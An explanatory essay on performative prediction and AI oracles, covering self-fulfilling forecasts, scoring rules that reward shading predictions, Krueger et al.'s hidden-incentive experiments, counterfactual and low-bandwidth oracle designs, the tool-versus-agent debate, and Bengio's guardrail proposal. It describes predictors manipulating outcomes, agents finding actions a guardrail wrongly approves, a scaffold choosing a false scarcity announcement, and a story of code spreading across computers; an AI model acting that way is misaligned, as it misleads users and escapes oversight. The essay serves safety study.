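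A better remedy is to measure how the predictions affect patients. The 2023 preprint recommends a trial that gives randomly chosen doctors access to the model, then compares their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. It also recommends models that predict each patient's outcome with and without treatment. The radiotherapy model predicted how long similar patients live, but the hospital needed to know how much longer they would live if treated.

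### A formula that moved a market

A theory written on paper can also be performative. The simplest kind of option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price on a later date. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what such an option should cost, given the share's current price, the fixed price, the time left, the interest rate and the share's volatility (how much its price tends to fluctuate). If a $100 share has a volatility of 20 per cent a year and interest rates are zero, the right to buy it for $100 in a year's time is worth about $7.97.

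The sociologist Donald MacKenzie has argued that the formula helped to create the prices it described. Option prices were at first some way from the formula's values, but moved towards them after 1973 as traders adopted it. A trader who trusts the formula will sell the option above if its price is $10 and buy it if its price is $6, and both trades push the price towards $7.97. If enough traders do this, the formula becomes more accurate because they use it.

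After the stock market crash of October 1987, option prices moved away from the formula again, as traders began to charge more than it implied for options that protect against a crash. The formula assumes that share prices change smoothly and that each share has a single volatility, and under those assumptions a fall that large is almost impossible. The close fit of earlier years was therefore poor evidence that the assumptions were true, and anyone who had taken it as proof would have underpriced the risk of a crash.

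It is hard to say how much of the earlier fit was due to the formula, because trading also became cheaper and more competitive, which could have brought prices closer to the formula's values even if nobody had used it. Still, the case shows that a theory can influence what it describes without a computer or a goal, as long as people trade on it.

### How bad can a self-consistent forecast be?

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Thinking Inside the Box*, has argued that self-confirming predictions can be arbitrarily bad. Self-consistency requires only that the forecast match the outcome, so a forecast of disaster meets the requirement if publishing it would cause the disaster, however terrible the disaster is.

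The bank forecaster outputs a single number, so the worst it can do is bring down the bank. An oracle that writes long reports can bring about a much wider range of outcomes. Suppose two hostile countries trust the same oracle and ask it what will happen next month. "The border will stay quiet" may come true because neither army moves. "Your neighbour will attack on the 14th" may also come true, because each government mobilises when it reads this and takes the other's mobilisation as confirmation. If the oracle searches for any answer that will come true once published, it could return either, without preferring war to peace.

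Consistency provides no protection, but this does not mean that disaster is likely. A forecast can cause only what its readers have the power to cause, so no forecast will make an asteroid hit the Earth. Many forecasts of disaster would also prevent what they predict. For example, people who believe a forecast of famine can import grain. The danger is greatest when each person's best response to the forecast is to help it come true, as in a bank run or an arms race, and when someone asks for a correct forecast without saying which of the correct ones would be acceptable.

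### When the effect is negligible

*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* lists four conditions for a self-fulfilling prediction. People must find it credible, they must use it, their use of it must be able to affect the situation, and that effect must bring about the predicted outcome. An eclipse forecast is credible and widely used, but it fails the third condition because using it does not affect the Moon. Mathematical answers fail this condition too.

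When people respond only weakly to a forecast, the forecaster can often ignore the effect. Suppose an event has a 10 per cent chance if the published forecast is zero, and each percentage point in the forecast adds 0.01 points to the true probability. The self-consistent forecast is then 0.10 / (1 − 0.01), or 10.1 per cent, a difference hardly anyone would notice. If each point added half a point instead, the self-consistent forecast would be 20 per cent.

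Keeping a forecast secret removes the effect only if nobody acts on it. In the radiotherapy example, patients didn't need to see the predictions to be affected, because their doctors acted on them. The number of people who rely on the same source also matters. One pessimistic doctor affects a few dozen patients, and colleagues who disagree will treat similar patients differently, which leaves some evidence of what the treatment can do. If every hospital used the same model, that evidence would disappear.

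A weak response to small changes in a forecast also does not show that larger changes are safe. Near 5.9 per cent, raising the forecast for the imaginary bank by one percentage point adds only about 0.3 points to the true probability, and the next correction removes most of the error. A forecaster who had only published figures in that range would have no data on what happens above 50 per cent.

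## Does rewarding accuracy give a predictor a reason to influence events?

The forecaster in the bank example only corrected its errors. Suppose its developers instead run several versions, score each one's forecasts, and keep the version with the best score. A version can then get the best score by judging banks well or by publishing forecasts that make banks easier to predict.

### Why a proper scoring rule rewards honesty

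A **proper scoring rule** is a way of grading forecasts under which forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe, provided the report does not affect the event. The logarithmic loss is one example. Another is the Brier loss, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is p and the forecaster reports q, the expected Brier loss is

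p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event and the second from misreporting. Suppose depositors never see the forecasts, and a bank has a 5.9 per cent chance of failing. An honest report has an expected loss of 0.0556, compared with 0.0576 for a report of 1.4 per cent. The forecaster cannot change p, so it can reduce its expected loss only by bringing q closer to p.

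Most research on scoring rules assumes that forecasts do not affect the events they predict. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

### A forecast that shades the truth

If depositors do read the forecasts, the true probability becomes f(q), the response curve from the last section, and the report affects both terms.

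| Published probability | True probability once published | Loss from uncertainty | Loss from misreporting | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9% | 5.9% | 0.0556 | 0 | 0.0556 |
| 1.4% | 5.1% | 0.0480 | 0.0013 | 0.0493 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.2500 | 0 | 0.2500 |
| 98.6% | 94.9% | 0.0480 | 0.0013 | 0.0493 |

Publishing a forecast of 1.4 per cent instead of 5.9 calms some depositors. Failure becomes a little less likely, which makes the outcome easier to predict and raises the predictor's expected score by more than the misreport lowers it. Lowering the forecast further would not improve the expected score, because depositors hardly react to changes in a forecast that is already so low.

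In this case the false forecast helps the bank slightly, although anyone who relies on it will underestimate the risk by a factor of more than three. But a forecast of 98.6 per cent has the same expected loss, and with that forecast the bank nearly always fails. Selection by score would push the forecaster towards one end of the range or the other, and the score does not favour the end where the bank survives.

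The size of the distortion depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic loss, the best low report is about 3.4 per cent.

### How large can the error be?

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues showed that this bank is not a special case. If someone draws a smooth response curve at random, then under mild assumptions the report with the best expected score is almost never self-consistent, leaving aside reports that give some outcome a probability of zero. They also proved a limit on the error. For a yes-or-no event and the Brier loss, it is

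|f(q) − q| ≤ |slope of f at q| × |q − ½|

The slope measures how strongly the report moves the true probability. The distance from one-half matters because a forecast of 50 per cent loses 0.25 whatever happens, so its forecaster has nothing to gain from influencing the event. The more extreme the forecast, the more its score depends on the outcome. For the bank, the slope at 1.4 per cent is 0.075 and the distance is 0.486, so their product is 0.036, which is the gap between the published 1.4 per cent and the true probability of 5.1 per cent.

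Even weak influence can noticeably distort a forecast. If each percentage point in the forecast moves the true probability by a tenth of a point, the error can reach five points, as when the predictor's best report is zero but the true probability is 5 per cent.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes. The best-scoring report was on average 0.10 away from the truth, about the same distance as overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by seven. In many of these cases the forecast strongly influenced the outcome, so the average is weak evidence about real forecasts.

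A better scoring rule can solve part of the problem. For yes-or-no events, if the forecaster's influence has a known limit, some proper rules make the error as small as the designer likes. But the stakes under these rules vary enormously with the probability, which Oesterheld and colleagues compare to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two-thirds and a few cents when it is near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model with audits.

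Even a rule that keeps the error small may favour one self-consistent forecast over another. The rule that Oesterheld and colleagues use in their proof gives higher scores when the first listed outcome is more likely. If the designer lists "the bank fails" first, the highest-scoring forecast of failure for this bank is close to 94.1 per cent. Listing "the bank survives" first gives higher scores to forecasts in which survival is more likely, but the designer has then chosen an outcome for the forecaster to bring about.

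### Which kinds of training create the pressure?

A better score for shading its predictions affects a predictor only if its training responds to the difference in scores. That depends on where the outcomes come from.

The simplest training fits a network to fixed past data. The network's outputs can't change whether a bank failed in 2008, so moving a forecast away from its best estimate only increases the expected loss. The same is true of reinforcement learning on questions already resolved. The developers hide the answer, the model gives a probability, and a program looks up what happened and calculates a reward. If the reward is a proper score, honest reporting gets the highest expected reward.

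The pressure can appear when developers publish forecasts and then train on what happened next, but ordinary retraining does not produce it. Retraining would remove the shading by bringing a forecast of 1.4 per cent back up to 5.9, through the same corrections as in the last section. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that such retraining treats the observed outcomes as given, so it does not favour one self-consistent forecast over another because it scores better.

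Developers who choose between versions by score, however, will favour shading. If one version publishes 5.9 per cent and another shades its forecast to 1.4, the second has the lower average loss, so they will keep it. Reinforcement learning has the same effect if the reward is the score on live forecasts. The effect is weak in this example, since developers would need roughly 9,000 forecasts from each version to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence. An automatic process that compares many versions on many kinds of question could still pick up differences that no person would notice.

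Steve Byrnes, a safety researcher, described a less obvious way a predictor could come to influence events in *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*. Suppose developers ask a text predictor to name a promising material for solar cells, then train it on articles about whatever it names. If articles on pyrite are confusing and those on hematite are clear, the system might name hematite because the text that follows will be easier to predict. A commenter called interstice replied that gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a network's parameters, only brings the network's predictions closer to the text it is trained on, and does not favour answers that make later text easier to predict. Byrnes agreed that the inference would be illogical but thought that a system built on rough heuristics might make it anyway.

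The AI forecasters of 2025 and 2026 are mostly language models, which are first trained on existing text. Some developers then add reinforcement learning on resolved questions. Neither stage rewards a model for influencing events. An incentive to do so arises when developers train or select the next version on live questions, such as who wins an election or whether a bank survives, whose outcomes the forecaster's published predictions could have affected. A public ranking on open questions could create the same incentive if developers abandon the versions that do badly. The incentive is probably weak now, because few events depend much on what one AI forecaster publishes, but it would grow if many people came to rely on the same one.

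Training on past data also doesn't determine how a model will behave once people read its forecasts. In the online essay *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes point out that the data contain no case in which the model's own prediction changed the outcome. Training may therefore produce a model that takes its influence into account or one that ignores it.

### An experiment on hidden incentives

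In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested when a learning system starts to improve its score by changing its own data. They call an incentive "hidden" if the system behaves as though the incentive did not exist, and "revealed" if enough training would teach the system to act on it.

In the first test, a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes trivial to predict. The program can accept a larger error now in return for smaller errors later.

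Programs with ordinary training passed the test and kept predicting close to zero. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which developers use to tune settings such as the size of each training step. It trains many copies of a program in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often began to make less accurate predictions that made the next round easier, even though the loss was the same as before. Ordinary training responds only to the error in the current round, but programs that happened to predict above 0.5 had better records when population-based training selected which ones to copy.

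The second test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma that a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point immediately but loses a full point in the next round. Krueger and colleagues set the programs to consider only the immediate reward, so the programs should always have defected. With population-based training, many learned to cooperate. Some programs trained with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also learned to cooperate, even though this training did not select among programs. In three of five runs, the Q-learning programs cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time. If a program usually repeats its last move, it cooperates mostly in rounds that follow cooperation. Rewards are higher in those rounds, so the program can overestimate the value of cooperating.

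The researchers also simulated a news site. Seeing an article increased users' interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw visited less often. Recommenders with population-based training learned to predict clicks faster than those without it, but they also changed users' interests more and drove some types of user away sooner. The additional change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate.

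As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the programs through separate copies of the environment, so that if a program made its surroundings easier to predict, the next program got the benefit. This mostly worked in the two tests but not on the simulated news site. The results show that developers can create the incentive by adding a routine tuning method, without changing what they reward. They don't show that real recommenders behave this way, because the researchers built all these environments so that programs could change their own data, and the simulated users were very simple.

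### A preference for predictable worlds

Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* explores where such incentives might lead a general prediction machine. A mathematician in the story warns that a learning algorithm won't necessarily settle on a self-fulfilling prophecy and could instead keep cycling between predictions, as the traffic forecaster in the last section did.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives a more direct argument. A capable predictor may know that people will read its answer, and account for the effects of that answer when making its prediction. If several answers would come true once published, accuracy alone favours the one that leads to the most predictable outcome. That outcome may be terrible, since "live humans are harder to predict than dead ones".

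People might refuse to act on a forecast of catastrophe, but a predictor that chose its answers for accuracy would then favour predictable futures that merely look good to its readers, who are poor judges of what the distant future should be like. People may also help to bring about an outcome that none of them wants, as in a bank run.

This argument is weakest where it assumes that a predictor will choose an answer because accuracy favours it. Training on past data does not reward a search for the most predictable future. *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats it as plausible that predictors will try to maximise accuracy, but doesn't assume that they generally will. The argument applies more directly to predictors that developers have selected based on how the predictors' own forecasts turned out. One suggested remedy is to ask only about the past, which no answer can change, but most of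 what people want from a forecaster concerns the future.

### The counterfactual oracle

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two designs that let people keep asking about the future. It deliberately assumes a worst case, in which the oracle is an agent that maximises its reward and at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it, giving it the highest possible reward.

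Their first design, the **counterfactual oracle**, earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. After each question, a random device determines whether the answer is "erased". If it is, no person sees it, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule. If it isn't, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and people then read the answer. The oracle doesn't know in advance which will happen, so its best strategy is to answer as if nobody will read it. It has no reason to manipulate readers, because nothing they do adds to its reward.

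Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. They made the forecasts partly self-fulfilling. If people read a forecast, the company's profit is 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. For a company that would earn 6 if nobody saw the forecast, the network learns to answer 6. When investors read this, the profit becomes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the forecast is wrong. The self-consistent forecast, which would still be correct after investors read it, is 10.5.

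The main drawback of this design is that the oracle describes a world in which nobody read its answer, and the more people rely on it, the less that world resembles their own. For the bank, the difference is small. If silence has the same effect as a forecast of zero, the oracle forecasts 5 per cent, and the true figure after publication is 5.7 per cent. For warnings, the counterfactual answer may even be more useful. A government that asks about a coming famine wants to know what will happen if it doesn't act, and hopes that publishing the answer will make it false.

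Training also takes many questions. If the device erases one answer in a hundred, the oracle gets 1,000 graded answers from 100,000 questions, and users have to do without the erased answers even when they need them. Users also can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes describe a similar problem with two companies whose counterfactual oracles both forecast chip prices. Each oracle ignores its own influence but accounts for the other's published forecast, so the two may settle on a self-fulfilling price that neither would have reached alone.

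*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasure happens only inside the model the system uses for planning. Users would not have to give up real answers, but the safety of the design would depend on that model.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

The second design, a **low-bandwidth oracle**, can only choose from a short list of answers that its operators have judged to be safe. For example, an oracle that can only name one of five companies cannot write a persuasive letter or a threat.

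Suppose the operators ask an oracle which of five shares will rise most next week, and give it a reward of 1 for naming the best, 0.75 for the second best, and so on down to 0. Left alone, share A would rise by 5 per cent and share B by 2, with the others behind. If buyers add two points to whichever share the oracle names, naming B brings it only to 4 per cent, so A remains the better answer. If buyers add four points, naming B brings it to 6 per cent, above A's 5. The oracle can then earn the full reward by naming either share, and its answer determines which one wins.

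A short list therefore limits the damage an answer can do but does not make the answer neutral. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend this design only for questions where announcing an answer does not change which answer is best. In this example, the operators would need to know how strongly buyers react to tell whether the question was suitable.

Breaking a large question into small ones can also get around the limit on message length. Suppose operators consider any message of five bits safe, which allows 32 options, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask two oracles for five bits each. This is safe if they can check and reward the first answer before asking for the second. Otherwise, the two oracles might each supply half of a dangerous message. A single oracle might also spread a dangerous message across several answers if its reward depends on all of them, so Armstrong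 and O'Rourke require that it maximize only the reward for its next answer.

Both designs rule out open-ended conversation. *Contest*, an online post that offered $1,000 for good questions to ask such oracles, acknowledges that users could no longer ask whatever they liked or discuss what a question meant.

### An oracle with no model of itself

The designs above control the oracle's reward or its answers. In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Byrnes proposed controlling what it knows. His oracle would build a detailed model of the world with no concept of "me" in it. It might learn from the news that a supercomputer in Mexico is running an AI project, but it would never conclude that it was that project. Byrnes argued that a system that did not know its answers had effects could not choose them for those effects.

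Users would ask the oracle about events in the world rather than for advice. For example, they could ask for the most probable scenario in which someone discovers a cure for cancer within ten years, then try the treatment it describes. If the cure made the oracle famous and users later asked about Alzheimer's disease, it might predict what scientists would learn from "the oracle in Mexico", and so predict its own answers. Byrnes suggested asking instead about a discovery by people with no access to AI oracles.

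A commenter on the post agreed that such an oracle would probably be safe but objected that nobody knows how to build one. The commenter argued that a system can predict the world better if it knows that it affects the world, so training for accuracy could well produce a system that works out what it is. Byrnes had used a future version of the language model GPT-2 as an example of a self-unaware system, but the commenter thought it could easily become self-aware. Byrnes called his post brainstorming, corrected one of its examples, and later replaced the post with *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*.

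Another commenter doubted that self-unawareness would be enough even if someone achieved it. Evolution has no model of itself, yet it has produced organisms that preserve themselves and acquire resources. This suggests that how developers select an oracle matters as well as what it knows. If they kept the versions that scored best on events that the oracle's forecasts had influenced, they could end up with one that slants its answers without knowing it.

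## What happens when people ask an oracle for plans?

People often want an oracle to tell them what to do, not only what will happen. To answer, the oracle has to compare possible plans and pick one, which looks a lot more like what an agent does. In 2012, Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether such an oracle can still be safe, and between them they made most of the arguments that people still use.

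### The 2012 exchange

Karnofsky's argument appears in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of the part of his essay that contains the Google Maps example. It has three premises:

1. Google Maps, which only displays routes, plans them better than he can and has no reason to trick anyone.
2. Programmers can set up nearly all existing software in the same way. IBM's Watson, which competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could simply display its leading answers with their scores.
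3. Intelligence seems to involve listing possible actions and scoring them before carrying any of them out. If these steps are separable, programmers can leave out the last one.

He concluded that even an AI far more capable than people could work as a tool, and that it would be much safer than an agent. He said he was not highly confident of the third premise. He also answered the objection that a planner would need to gather data, which is itself a kind of action. He said a tool takes its data as fixed and can recommend collecting more if that would help.

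Yudkowsky's answer, *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, also comes down to three premises:

1. No program can check every possible plan for a hard problem. It has to take shortcuts, so the plan it finds depends on the shortcuts as well as on the criterion.
2. People often can't check the result. If they ask the chess computer Deep Blue why they should move a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations.
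3. If designers respond by requiring plans that people can understand, the program has to predict how users will react to different explanations and choose between explanations on that basis.

He concluded that building a safe planning oracle would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent. In his view, an instruction to only make suggestions is "just more English" until someone turns it into mathematics.

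He illustrated the first premise with the Rubik's Cube. A computer can work out exactly what any sequence of turns will do, but he said researchers took about 30 years to show that some positions need 20 moves and to find a method that solves every position in 20 or fewer. An oracle that was better than people at problems like this would have to do original research and write its own programs.

The third premise matters most for an oracle without goals, because a program that chooses explanations for their effect on the reader is an agent in the sense used here. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that he will certainly die of it soon, because it has predicted that he will then take his own life, which would end the disease at no cost.

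Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagree about how the plan gets from the program to the user. In the comments on Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky proposed that a fixed procedure, with no criterion of its own, should print the plan and answer questions about its effects. People would examine the plan, adjust the program until its plans looked safe, and then carry one out by other means. He pointed out that developers have repeatedly built interfaces that make complicated software understandable. Yudkowsky doubted that this would continue. He mentioned that the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like, blended 107 algorithms. Karnofsky suspected that its developers had good ways to see why it made its recommendations.

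Neither Karnofsky nor Yudkowsky settled this, and the answer probably depends on the kind of plan. A driver can see where a route goes, and a proof checker can verify a proof that nobody understands. A drug is harder to check, because a chemist can understand every step of making it and still not know what it will do to a patient. Karnofsky's procedure works best when people can try a plan on a small scale first. Yudkowsky accepted that a planning oracle might turn out to be the best design, but he objected to the idea that it was obviously safe.

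### A plan to cure cancer

Suppose a health ministry asks an oracle, "How can cancer be cured?" The oracle needs a criterion to compare plans, so its operators tell it to count how many of the country's 100,000 annual cancer deaths each plan would prevent. It considers three plans (the numbers are invented).

| Plan | Cancer deaths prevented | Deaths from other causes added | Change in total deaths |
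|---|---|---|---|
| Screen people earlier and use existing drugs | 20,000 | 500 | −19,500 |
| Develop a new drug for patients | 50,000 | 2,000 | −48,000 |
| Give everyone over 40 a drug that slows cell division | 80,000 | 90,000 | +10,000 |

The oracle recommends the third plan. Slowing cell division prevents many tumours, but it also stops the body from replacing its blood and immune cells, so many people die of infections. Some of them would otherwise have died of cancer, and the criterion counts those as cancer deaths prevented, so the side effect improves the plan's score.

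Nothing in the oracle favours killing people. Anyone who sorted the table by its second column would get the same recommendation. The same kind of failure can happen with a physical theory. If an engineer uses accurate equations to find the lightest bridge that will carry a given load, but forgets about wind, the result will be a bridge that a storm can knock down.

A more thorough search makes this worse. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 plans have a terrible side effect, and that all 10 score higher than any safe plan because they sacrifice something the criterion doesn't measure. A committee that considers 20 plans at random has about an 18 per cent chance of coming across any of the 10, whereas a program that scores all 1,000 will always recommend one of them.

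The ministry can improve the criterion by ranking plans by total deaths, which puts the new drug first. But total deaths leaves out pain, cost and consent, and a wider search might find a plan that saves more lives by confining people to hospital. The ministry can correct the criterion again, but only for harms that somebody has thought of.

Karnofsky would ask the tool what else the plan does. That works in this example, since a single question about infections would expose the problem. Yudkowsky objected that every action has a vast number of consequences, so a complete list would be useless. Someone has to decide which ones to report, and that requires knowing what people care about. He imagined two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A program that doesn't know the music matters to anyone may not list its loss as an effect.

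### Asking for the probability of a plan's effects

The ministry could instead write its own plans and ask the oracle about each one. For example, it could ask, "If we give this drug to everyone over 40, what is the probability that total deaths will rise?" Given the evidence, this question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on what the ministry hopes to achieve. The oracle returns one number and does not choose the plan.

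Karnofsky's tool has to predict the outcome of each action before scoring it, so it is a predictor with a criterion and a search added. When the ministry asks only for probabilities, people do the searching, and they consider far fewer plans than the tool would, most of them similar to ones already tried.

Asking for probabilities is less safe if people automate the questions. Suppose the predictor wrongly rates one dangerous plan in a thousand as safe. Someone who asks about a single dangerous plan is very unlikely to be misled. But a program that writes 10,000 dangerous plans and keeps the ones rated safe will keep about ten, all of them dangerous, even though the predictor's average accuracy is the same in both cases.

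### When the best answer is an agent

An oracle's highest-scoring plan may be to build an agent. *Tools want to become agents*, an online post from 2014, argued that the best plan makes the most of the user's resources, including the AI itself. For almost any goal, a very capable planner might therefore recommend turning itself into an agent with that goal. It could also recommend a complicated plan that has this effect less obviously.

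One commenter replied that Google Maps doesn't give directions to Timbuktu when someone asks for the way to Tunbridge Wells, and that a tool told to do a limited task and stop will stop. This is sound if the tool does the task itself. But a tool that only suggests plans can suggest one that creates an agent, and then stop.

In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, the writer Veedrac tells a story about how this could happen with a language model. The model only predicts text. It has no wants or memory, and it can't think further ahead than a person could in about ten seconds. Its owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, it replies with a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas and for code to carry out each one, then runs all the code.

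In the story, the owner doesn't run the program, but Veedrac describes what might have happened if they had. The code might have crashed, or placed a dozen orders for paperclips. In the worst version, one of the many copies of the model writes code to fix the poor coordination among them. The programs then multiply, take over other computers on the network, and keep improving the whole system. The model itself never changes. It suggested the program because that was a good answer to the question, and it had been trained to answer questions well.

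Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from very effective answers, and that agents are just one of the most effective things an answer can call for. A rule against agents would therefore not be enough. If the owner forbids the model to call itself, its answer can be to call a different model. If the owner asks only for advice on running a factory, the advice might be to invent self-replicating machines, which someone could later turn into a weapon.

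The story shows how an agent could come from a system without goals, but not how likely this is. The worst version requires working code, a model good enough to keep improving the system, access to a lot of computers, and somebody to run the program. Veedrac accepts that the owner would find it harder to resist running the program if an intelligent agent were trying to persuade them. A model without goals does nothing to overcome the owner's doubts, so caution is more likely to stop the owner from running it.

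### A few lines of code

People do not have to wait for an oracle to suggest this kind of program, because it is easy to write. Suppose a theatre wants to sell its remaining tickets and has an oracle that answers questions in text:

```
goal = "sell 1,000 tickets by Friday"
repeat every hour:
    news = read sales figures and messages
    options = ask oracle: "Given this news, what could we try next?"
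    for each option:
        p = ask oracle: "If we do this, how likely are we to reach the goal?"
    carry out the option with the highest p
```

Every call to the oracle is an ordinary question, and the oracle doesn't need to remember any of them. The surrounding code supplies the goal, keeps track of events and takes the actions. If customers stop reading the theatre's emails, the oracle's estimate for another email will fall and the program will try something else. The combined system is an agent because it selects its actions for their effects, although the oracle inside it hasn't changed.

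The program also has the same weakness as the cancer example. Suppose the oracle gives a 40 per cent chance of success for another email, 60 per cent for a discount, and 70 per cent for a false announcement that only a few seats are left. The program will make the false announcement. A manager reading the same list would probably have rejected that option, but the manager is no longer involved.

One remedy is to add another question before the last line, such as "If we do this, how likely is it that customers will be deceived?", and skip any option whose answer is above 1 per cent. The program will then offer the discount.

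### Building agents from a predictor on purpose

Bengio's proposal for safe agents has much the same structure. The Scientist AI's predictor is the oracle, and a scaffold is the surrounding code. In the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, the predictor also serves as a **guardrail** by estimating the probability that an action, including publishing an answer, will cause a specified harm. If that probability is too high, the system withholds the answer or falls back on a safe alternative.

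The paper measures the added risk in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen. If a harm has a 1 per cent chance when the system doesn't answer and a 2 per cent chance when it does, the odds roughly double, and their natural logarithm rises by 0.70. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would block the answer. It would also block an answer that raised a risk from one in a million to two in a million, so the rule is strict for rare harms. It is less strict when a harm is already likely, and an answer that raised the chance from 50 to 60 per cent would pass because it would add only 0.41.

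In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Bengio said he had focused too much on non-agentic oracles in earlier presentations, because the world is demanding and building agents. In the short term, he wants companies to use the predictor as a guardrail for the agents they already have. After that, he wants to build a "Scientist AI" agent by asking the predictor how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal.

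The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, mentioned the criticism that people could too easily turn the original plan's oracle into an agent this way. Bengio agreed that they could, and said the difficulty was keeping the result safe. If developers separately train an agent that is much smarter than the guardrail, it may learn to find actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. This is the same problem as the 10,000 dangerous plans, except that a learning system does the search.

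Bengio proposed two defences. First, the predictor would estimate how reliable each of its answers is, so that the system could reject an action when the estimate of harm was unreliable. Second, developers would train the agent and the guardrail together as one network, and avoid pushing the agent towards actions where the guardrail is uncertain. He compared training them separately to a contest against an adversary, which an imperfect guardrail will eventually lose.

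Bengio also partly addresses the problem of what a criterion leaves out. He does not try to define harm with a formula, and if the word could mean several things in a particular case, he expects the predictor to give a probability further from zero and the guardrail to refuse. This helps more when someone has asked about a harm in vague terms than when nobody has asked about it.

The 2026 paper leaves the safety of agentic scaffolds out of its argument, so the case for the agent rests on the reasoning Bengio outlined in the interview. He also acknowledged that someone could remove the guardrail. Training a competitive agent would need about as much computing power as the leading models use, which LawZero can't afford on its own.

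### Do tools stay tools?

Even if oracles are safer than agents, people may not be content with them. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that competition will favour agents because people are slow. Suppose an AI takes nine minutes to analyse a trade and a person takes one minute to approve it. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, the whole process takes about 65 seconds, and the person takes 60 of them. Removing the person would then save about 92% of the time, compared with 10% before the AI became faster.

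People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", human players work with chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose between moves the programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and people now mostly help to prepare openings.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent as well as faster, because a system that can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think will learn more. An agent can also do anything a tool can, because it can refrain from acting. The best agent should therefore perform at least as well as the best tool, provided it learns when not to act, but this argument does not show how large the advantage is. Language models learn much of what they know by predicting a fixed collection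 of text, without acting in the world.

In 2019, Drexler described an alternative in which general intelligence comes from a comprehensive range of AI services instead of a single agent. A company might use one service to translate documents, another to design proteins and a third to check the designs. Each has a limited job, and people can combine them without giving any of them an open-ended goal. In a later passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, Drexler wrote that he takes the importance of concerns about the danger of agents as given.

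Developments in 2025 and 2026 mostly support Gwern's view of what companies want to build. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies are making their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. The book's argument depends on this being true, but Bengio, who has spent years promoting non-agentic AI, says much the same. The model that found the attack on HAWK in 2026 used tools and worked with copies of itself.

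Bounded services are still in use. The protein design models that researchers tested in 2025 and Lean's kernel each do one job. In the interview, Bengio said that some of the monitors companies use on their agents are small networks trained only to predict particular harms. Drexler was right that such services can be very useful, but people use them alongside and inside agents rather than instead of them.

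Gwern accepts that regulation or fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the move to agents. Companies also have less commercial reason to switch when approval takes up little of the total time. A minute of review matters a lot to a trading firm, but hardly at all to a company that will spend eight years testing a drug.

### People who take the advice

A tool is only as safe as its user's decisions, and users have good reasons to stop checking. Suppose that 5 out of every 1,000 plans from an oracle are dangerous. A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones will miss one in every 2,000 plans. But because nearly all the plans are good, the reviewer may well start to skim. If the catch rate falls to 20 per cent, the reviewer will miss eight in every 2,000, even though the oracle is no worse.

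Gwern makes a similar point about drivers who follow satellite navigation and lose the ability to notice its mistakes. He also cites Armstrong's warning that a summary of a plan may leave out the main drawback or present the plan in the most attractive light.

The novices in the biology trial described earlier also lacked the knowledge to judge the models' wrong advice, but the trial did not measure how many mistakes they would have caught if they had trusted the models less.

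A system that tries to influence its users has a further advantage, because AI is now very good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI changed people's attitudes in written conversations more than ordinary people or elite competitive debaters did. In one study, 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, shifted attitudes by 6.9 percentage points. The AI shifted them by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did (95 per cent confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5).

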